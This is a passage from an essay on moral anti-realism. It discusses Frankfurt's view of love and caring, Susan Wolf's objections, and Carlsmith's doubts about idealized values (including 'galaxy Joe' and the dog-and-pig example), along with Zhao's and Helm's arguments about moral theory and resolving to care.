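Frankfurt shows much less regret. He denies that anything is important in itself, but he still thinks some preferences are irrational. Hume held that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger is not irrational. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but he says anyone who had it would be a lunatic. The defect would be in his will, even if he reasoned faultlessly. A sane person could not bring himself to make that choice. Anyone who had to weigh it up first would have something wrong with him, even if he decided against it.

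Frankfurt says much the same about people who love death, disability or suffering for its own sake. He thinks the will of such a person is "not so much in error as it is deformed". The person hasn't overlooked or misunderstood anything, and all we can do is express our bewilderment and revulsion.

This lets an anti-realist call Caligula's will deformed, but only by the standard of what human beings cannot help caring about. Clippy could use the same reasoning to call our wills deformed. A more practical problem is that the diagnosis doesn't apply to most cruel people. The men in the alley want to be healthy and entertained, like everyone else, and they can bring themselves to kick a stranger.

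In *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, Suikkanen objects with the case of a rapist who loves neither his victim nor any moral ideal. On Frankfurt's account, this man has no reason to stop. Suikkanen is at least as certain that the man does have a reason as he is of having hands himself, so he concludes that Frankfurt's argument probably has a false premise. Frankfurt can still call the man evil and be angry with him. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly thought that a husband with no motive to treat his wife better had no reason to do so, but that we could still call him selfish and brutal. Suikkanen replies that moral requirements are hollow if they give people no reason to comply.

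The philosopher Mark Schroeder tries to find reasons for everyone by letting any desire provide one. For example, the rapist might want to see an old classmate on the evening news, which would give him a reason not to commit the rape if it would make him miss his train home. Frankfurt can't use this solution because he denies that a mere desire gives anyone a reason, but this isn't much of a loss, since a reason of that sort has nothing to do with the victim.

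Suikkanen's certainty may partly be the certainty we all share that someone should stop the man and that he deserves our anger, and Frankfurt can agree with that. It is less obvious that the man also has a reason that he could never recognise. If he does, he is alienated from what he should do, a condition Carlsmith hopes to rule out for himself. Internalist realists can avoid both problems, since they think the man would see his reason if he really understood, but Carlsmith thinks they lack even a rudimentary picture of how this would work.

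### Does it matter whether what we love is worth loving?

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2009) agrees with Frankfurt that many of our reasons come from love. When she visits her brother in hospital, or stays up all night sewing her daughter a Halloween costume, her reasons are neither selfish nor moral. But she also thinks that anyone who wants to talk about meaning in life must accept some objectivity about value. In a 2002 essay, quoted in Partridge's *Affinity, Worth, and Fecundity* (2020), she wrote that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

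Wolf doesn't think that people should love things in proportion to their merit. Fermandois explains in *Harry Frankfurt, el amor y la vida buena* (2021) that she grants there is something repellent about a mother who loves one son more because he is cleverer or more generous. But parents mind what their children care about. They don't want a child to spend all his time and money following a pop group, let alone cultivate a hatred of some group of people.

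Frankfurt replied that devotion to what one loves is enough to make a life meaningful, whatever the object is worth. He said that immoral lives may be good to live, and applied this to Hitler, who presumably found his life exciting and absorbing. He thought the immorality of Hitler's life made it worse for Hitler only if he cared about morality, or if it damaged other things he cared about. Fermandois finds this hard to accept, and many people would say that such a life was not good even for Hitler. The claim is less shocking if "good to live" refers only to what a life offers the person who lives it. Frankfurt never thought that love makes people good. The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love* quotes him as saying that love's function is just to make people's lives meaningful.

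Wolf's example of the parents shows that people judge each other's loves, but not that they judge by a standard independent of what anyone cares about. A father dismayed by his daughter's hatreds may be speaking from his own cares. He may also think she would stop hating the people she hates if she knew them. Frankfurt allows that our loves can be misguided because we misunderstand what we love, or ourselves, or because one love gets in the way of another. But once we have learned all we can about these things, he says, "There is nothing else to get right". If the daughter understood everything and still hated them, her father could oppose her, but he couldn't show her that she was wrong.

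Wolf's later work challenges the anti-realist more directly. According to Partridge, she thinks the attraction itself involves seeing its object as worthwhile independently of oneself. If so, someone who stopped believing in such worth might lose part of his attachment too. Frankfurt denies that devotion requires thinking its object is good. He seems right about the father who gets up in the night for his sick daughter, but he is less convincing about a mathematician who has given thirty years to one problem. If she decided that the problem mattered only because she cared about it, she might reasonably wonder whether to go on caring.

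Fermandois suggests that Frankfurt's claim that we need no reasons holds only for love, not for caring in general. This fits the two cases, but it helps the mathematician only if she loves her problem as the father loves his daughter. If she doesn't, an anti-realist could point to other things she cares about that the solution would serve, but there may not be any.

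## Are a person's true values discovered or chosen?

Carlsmith's anti-realist says that you should do whatever you would want if you understood everything. This assumes that there is some particular thing you would want. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts this assumption, although the view that relies on it had been roughly his own best guess about ethics. That view, idealizing subjectivism, holds that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the facts or reflecting for a very long time. The word "because" distinguishes the view from internalist realism.

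Idealizing subjectivism appeals to people who doubt that values exist out in the world but still think they can be wrong about what to value. In Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised she was only trying to impress a friend. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and wishes she didn't. An idealizing subjectivist can say that these people are making mistakes, because better versions of them would want something else.

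### Galaxy Joe

If programmers wrote a paperclip maximizer's goal into it, it doesn't need idealizing, because anyone can read the goal to learn what it values. Carlsmith assumes that human desires, habits and beliefs are instead a tangle, which idealization is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. But many processes could do that, including brain surgery that left you wanting only to eat bricks. A subjectivist has to say which processes are improvements. He can't say that the good ones lead to the right values, because on his view no values are right until the process has finished.

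To know everything, a person would have to become something like a god. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe", who shows him a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines that are computing something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have become an alien whose values have nothing to do with Carlsmith's.

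The same doubt arises about a novel that turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you know that the novel would convert you too, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. After reading it, you would believe that it had opened your eyes, but you would also believe that if it had brainwashed you.

### Three ways to choose an idealization

One way to choose a procedure is to look for one that is best whatever anyone's attitudes are. Giving people full information is the obvious candidate, and it works for Alfred, who only needs to learn that his puppy is a robot. It does less for Harriet, who may already know all about her two conflicting wishes. If facts can't determine what people should want for its own sake, more facts won't help. The order in which people learn things may also affect their values. In Carlsmith's example, you meet a woman who loves the Stoics,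 move to Delaware with her and start reading Seneca. If you had met someone else first, you might have ended up with other values, even if you eventually read all the same books.

Another way is to rely on your actual attitudes. For example, if you trust yourself most when you are calm and well informed, you could let that self determine your values. But people can be as torn about which self to trust as they are about anything else, and telling them to settle it by the best method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to take a vote. This approach also gives your preferences about idealization priority over all your other preferences. Carlsmith asks why Harriet's desire to be rid of her spite should override the spite, when both are just desires. People also sometimes criticise their preferences about how to reflect. If you learned that your favourite way of reflecting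 would make you give up something you cherish, you might reasonably conclude that you had trusted the wrong method.

The remaining option is to use whatever procedure your idealized self would choose. This is circular, because you need a procedure to find out who your idealized self is. Many procedures would also produce a self who approves of them. Someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could easily make you grateful for it. You could try to end the circle by stipulating that ten copies of you will think for a thousand years and give the final verdict, but Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

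### Advisers without authority

A subjectivist could reply that all sensible procedures might lead to the same values, though nobody knows whether they would. More plausibly, your idealized selves would disagree about many things but agree about enough to settle some questions. Carlsmith says that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake for him. The phrase "what I would value on reflection" may be useful despite being vague, just as "bald" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have.

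This seems good enough for most ordinary decisions. It helps less with galaxy Joe and the puppies, where the selves might well disagree. It also depends on what counts as "plausible". Some process could produce a version of Carlsmith who enjoyed torturing cats, and he hasn't supplied the standard he needs to exclude that version.

Carlsmith accepts much of the reply, but he thinks that even complete agreement among his idealized selves wouldn't bind him. When a friend was upset that his own idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. What a person would want under certain conditions is one more fact about them, and they still have to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith therefore treats idealized selves as advisers, and people can choose which of them to listen to. He imagines a civilization of ghostly copies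 of himself who explore and argue for as long as they like. He would trust them at first, but less as they became strange to him. Deciding whether they had gone wrong would ultimately be "an act of creation, rather than an attempt at discovery".

Carlsmith takes this contrast between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang, though he says his meaning may differ from hers. People usually think that being rational means recognising reasons and responding to them. In *What is it to be a rational agent?* (2020), Chang explores the idea that rational agents also create reasons. A passive idealizer treats his idealized values much as a realist treats the true ones, as something already there to obey. Carlsmith shows how this can go wrong. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would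 do in your present situation, which doesn't help you decide, so you simply have to choose.

This conclusion takes away a comfort from Carlsmith's prisoner in Hell, the thought that his wisest self would endorse the right choice. If he has many wise selves and may reject any of them, he can't look forward to a single verdict. He might even find their values as foreign as an externalist's moral facts. The prisoner can refuse to give them authority, but then it is hard to say what he would be getting wrong if he ignored good advice. Carlsmith says that the choices he has in mind are in a sense infallible. He is moderately hopeful that they needn't be arbitrary, but he admits he hasn't worked out why. He notes that a person making such a choice cares about the outcome, unlike someone picking between two identical things. But a fanatic also cares about the outcome, so caring isn't enough to show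 that a choice isn't arbitrary.

### Why reason about values at all?

If your values are partly up to you, it may seem pointless to reason about them. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith considers three claims that can't all be true: you must save a nearby child from drowning even if it ruins your expensive suit; you may buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child; and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. A realist will want to know which claim is false, but an anti-realist might ignore the inconsistency and keep doing whatever seems right each time.

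Some anti-realists say they just happen to like consistency, but Carlsmith thinks this taste is too weak to weigh against suffering and death. Others warn that inconsistent preferences expose you to money pumps. If you prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples, someone can charge you a little for each swap until you have your apple back and less money. Carlsmith likes this argument less than he used to. Such traps seem rare in real life, and to escape them for good you have to give up a preference you really had, so you may prefer to lose the money.

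In *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith answers that ethical reasoning lets people take responsibility for what they are doing with their lives. They can use it to learn what is possible, since nobody can follow a policy that contradicts itself. They can also learn what they are like. For example, a man who writes that all men are created equal may then notice that he owns slaves. Finally, ethical reasoning can help people choose what to be, which Carlsmith finds hardest to explain.

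### The dog and the pig

In an example from Carlsmith, you are eating pork chops with a friend, who tells you about a man who beats his dog, keeps it in a metal crate too cramped for it to roll over, and plans to eat it. You are horrified. Then you remember that factory farms treat pigs in much the same way, and you expect that pigs are about as conscious as dogs. If your horror spreads to the pigs, you have learned something about what you care about. In the harder version of the example, you feel nothing for the pigs.

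Suppose the thought of a dog in a crate horrifies you, but you are indifferent to pigs, and you wonder why. Soft fur doesn't seem to explain it, since the thought of a hippo in a crate upsets you too. You find that you respond to the animals your culture values, and that it came to value them through accidents of farming, zoos and cuteness. A realist may say that this discredits your indifference to pigs. Carlsmith thinks anti-realists are often too quick to agree, since every feeling has some cause, including your horror about the dog. The description that best fits your reactions is that you care about the animals your culture favours. If that is all there is to your values, they give you no reason to stop eating pork.

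But you can also do what Carlsmith calls looking again. You ask what you minded about the dog being beaten. You imagine sitting on the concrete next to the pig. He connects this with what the philosopher Simone Weil called attention, and says that it can change a person as well as inform them. He also admits that it pulls him towards realism, because it doesn't feel like studying his own reactions.

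Suppose you decide that the dog's suffering was what bothered you, and that the pig suffers just as much, but you still feel nothing for the pig. Carlsmith thinks it is still an open question whether you care about the pig, because you haven't chosen yet. If you put down the pork chop because of the pig's suffering, it will have been true all along that something in you could be moved by that suffering, and he thinks this deserves to be called care. He relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if there is already a fact about what they will choose. Someone else might predict what you will do, but you can't wait for their prediction because you have to make the choice yourself.

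Carlsmith seems right that your past reactions don't settle what you should do next. But by the same reasoning, finishing the pork chop makes it true that the pig's suffering didn't move you enough, and nothing in his account implies that you chose badly. He acknowledges this weakness. He says that anti-realist talk about what people care about "isn't enough" in the face of a concentration camp, though he wonders whether objective values would be enough either. He also accepts that nobody can simply choose to love eating bricks, and that he has no rigorous account of how understanding yourself fits with creating yourself.

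### Zhao's doubts about moral theory

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Michael Zhao thinks that anti-realists may have no good reason to pursue what he calls radical moral theorizing, the search for a consistent, simple and deep theory even if that means giving up many ordinary moral judgments. Utilitarianism is an example of such a theory.

Realists can defend this search the way scientists defend simple explanations. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably wrote them together. Similarly, suppose that ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If each is wrong for a separate reason, this is one of 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are twenty features it might have been, this is one of only twenty possible combinations. If all the combinations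 were equally likely on each hypothesis, the single-feature hypothesis makes the one we find about fifty times more probable. That hypothesis may therefore be worth believing even if it conflicts with some of our judgments, unless we are very sure of those judgments or already expected the moral truth to be complicated.

Without a moral truth to find, this defence fails, and Zhao thinks the alternatives fail too. Simple theories aren't always easier to use. People make most everyday moral judgments without effort, while a utilitarian might have to calculate the consequences of many acts. People also don't always reject a distinction when nothing deeper explains it. Most people think drowning someone is much worse than letting him drown, and they would probably go on thinking so even without a deeper explanation. Finally, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett said he wanted general principles because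 of his wish "to be whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao replies that this is a personal preference, and that condemning others because of it would be self-assertive, like insisting on a film when everyone else wants to go to the park.

This last objection matters most here because Bennett's wish is close to Carlsmith's ideal of seeing yourself whole. The objection is weak against someone who is deciding whether to eat his own pork chop. It is stronger if he goes on to blame the other diners, but then it seems to rule out too much moral criticism. For an anti-realist, horror at factory farms also rests on attitudes that many people don't share, and it would be odd if that alone obliged him to keep quiet.

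Zhao still allows anti-realists to drop distinctions they don't endorse on reflection, which is enough for the case of the dog and the pig. His argument is a bigger problem for someone who follows a theory to the conclusion that enough barely happy lizards would be better than a utopia. Carlsmith has realist friends who accept such conclusions but say they would stop if they became anti-realists.

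Zhao uses "realism" for any view on which there are moral truths in a demanding sense, even truths that depend on people's minds. An idealizing subjectivist might therefore count as a realist, and could defend simple theories as good guesses about what his idealized self would value. Carlsmith can't easily use this defence, because he denies that any idealized self has the final say.

### Resolving to care

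Carlsmith asks why Harriet's desire about her spite should take priority, which is close to Watson's objection that a second-order desire is just one more competing desire. Frankfurt later answered that a second-order desire has authority when the person is satisfied with it. His answer may settle Harriet's case if she has no wish to reconsider her disapproval of her spite, but it doesn't help people who are still torn, who most need an idealized self to consult.

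Frankfurt would tell people to start by finding out what they already care about, which he thinks they can't change just by deciding to. "What we love is not up to us," he writes, in a passage that Moran quotes. A mother who decides to give up her child, and then finds she can't, learns from that failure what she cares about. Carlsmith could agree about what she cares about, since he looks at what people finally do. But she ran into a limit that was already there, whereas someone deciding whether to finish a pork chop could do either.

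Moran objects that very little is under our immediate voluntary control. A man can't get himself to work just by deciding to, and he can't always recall a name when he wants it, but these are still things he does. He also forms beliefs by reasoning, though he can't believe whatever he likes. He might play a similar part in shaping what he cares about.

Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* explains how this could happen. Martin is an executive who finds it a chore to spend time with his family. He feels no great loss, but he can see that he and his children are missing something, so he resolves to start caring about their interests. On Helm's account, he doesn't care about them yet. To care about his daughter's soccer, he would need a whole pattern of emotions and desires, such as looking forward to her games, hoping for an upset and being angry at biased referees. He can't produce all this by deciding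 to, but he can go to the games and behave as if he cared until it becomes a habit. He will have succeeded when he cheers because she is winning, not because he thinks good fathers cheer.

Helm calls this ability to change what you care about freedom of the heart, and he thinks Frankfurt's theory has no room for it. He also argues that someone can have a second-order desire to help the victims of a distant famine, and no desires that conflict with it, without caring about them. By this standard, if you refuse the chop with a cold heart, you only wish to care about the pig. Carlsmith would disagree. He thinks that if you really treat distant and nearby people equally, and do so for the sake of treating them equally, you care about them equally, however little you feel for the distant ones. Frankfurt agrees with Helm that a decision isn't enough, but he thinks love can exist without warm feelings.

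Suppose a woman has given money to famine relief for twenty years. She reads the reports and changes charities when she learns that hers is wasteful, but she rarely feels much about it. It would be strange to say that she doesn't care about the victims. Martin has only made a resolution, but she has acted on hers for decades. Frankfurt's definition of caring accounts for this difference well, because it requires a person to sustain a desire and to feel it as a lapse if he neglects it. If you put down the chop but order bacon the next morning without a qualm, you haven't come to care about pigs. You probably have if you keep refusing pork and it bothers you when you slip, even if you never grow fond of pigs. Carlsmith is therefore right that choosing can help make it true that you care, but it usually takes more than one choice.

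Your reason for refusing pork also matters. If you give it up only to be consistent, you care about consistency rather than the pigs. One test is whether you would be glad to hear that farms had stopped using crates, even if you had nothing to do with it. This test concedes something to Helm, since being glad is a feeling, though it needn't be a strong one.
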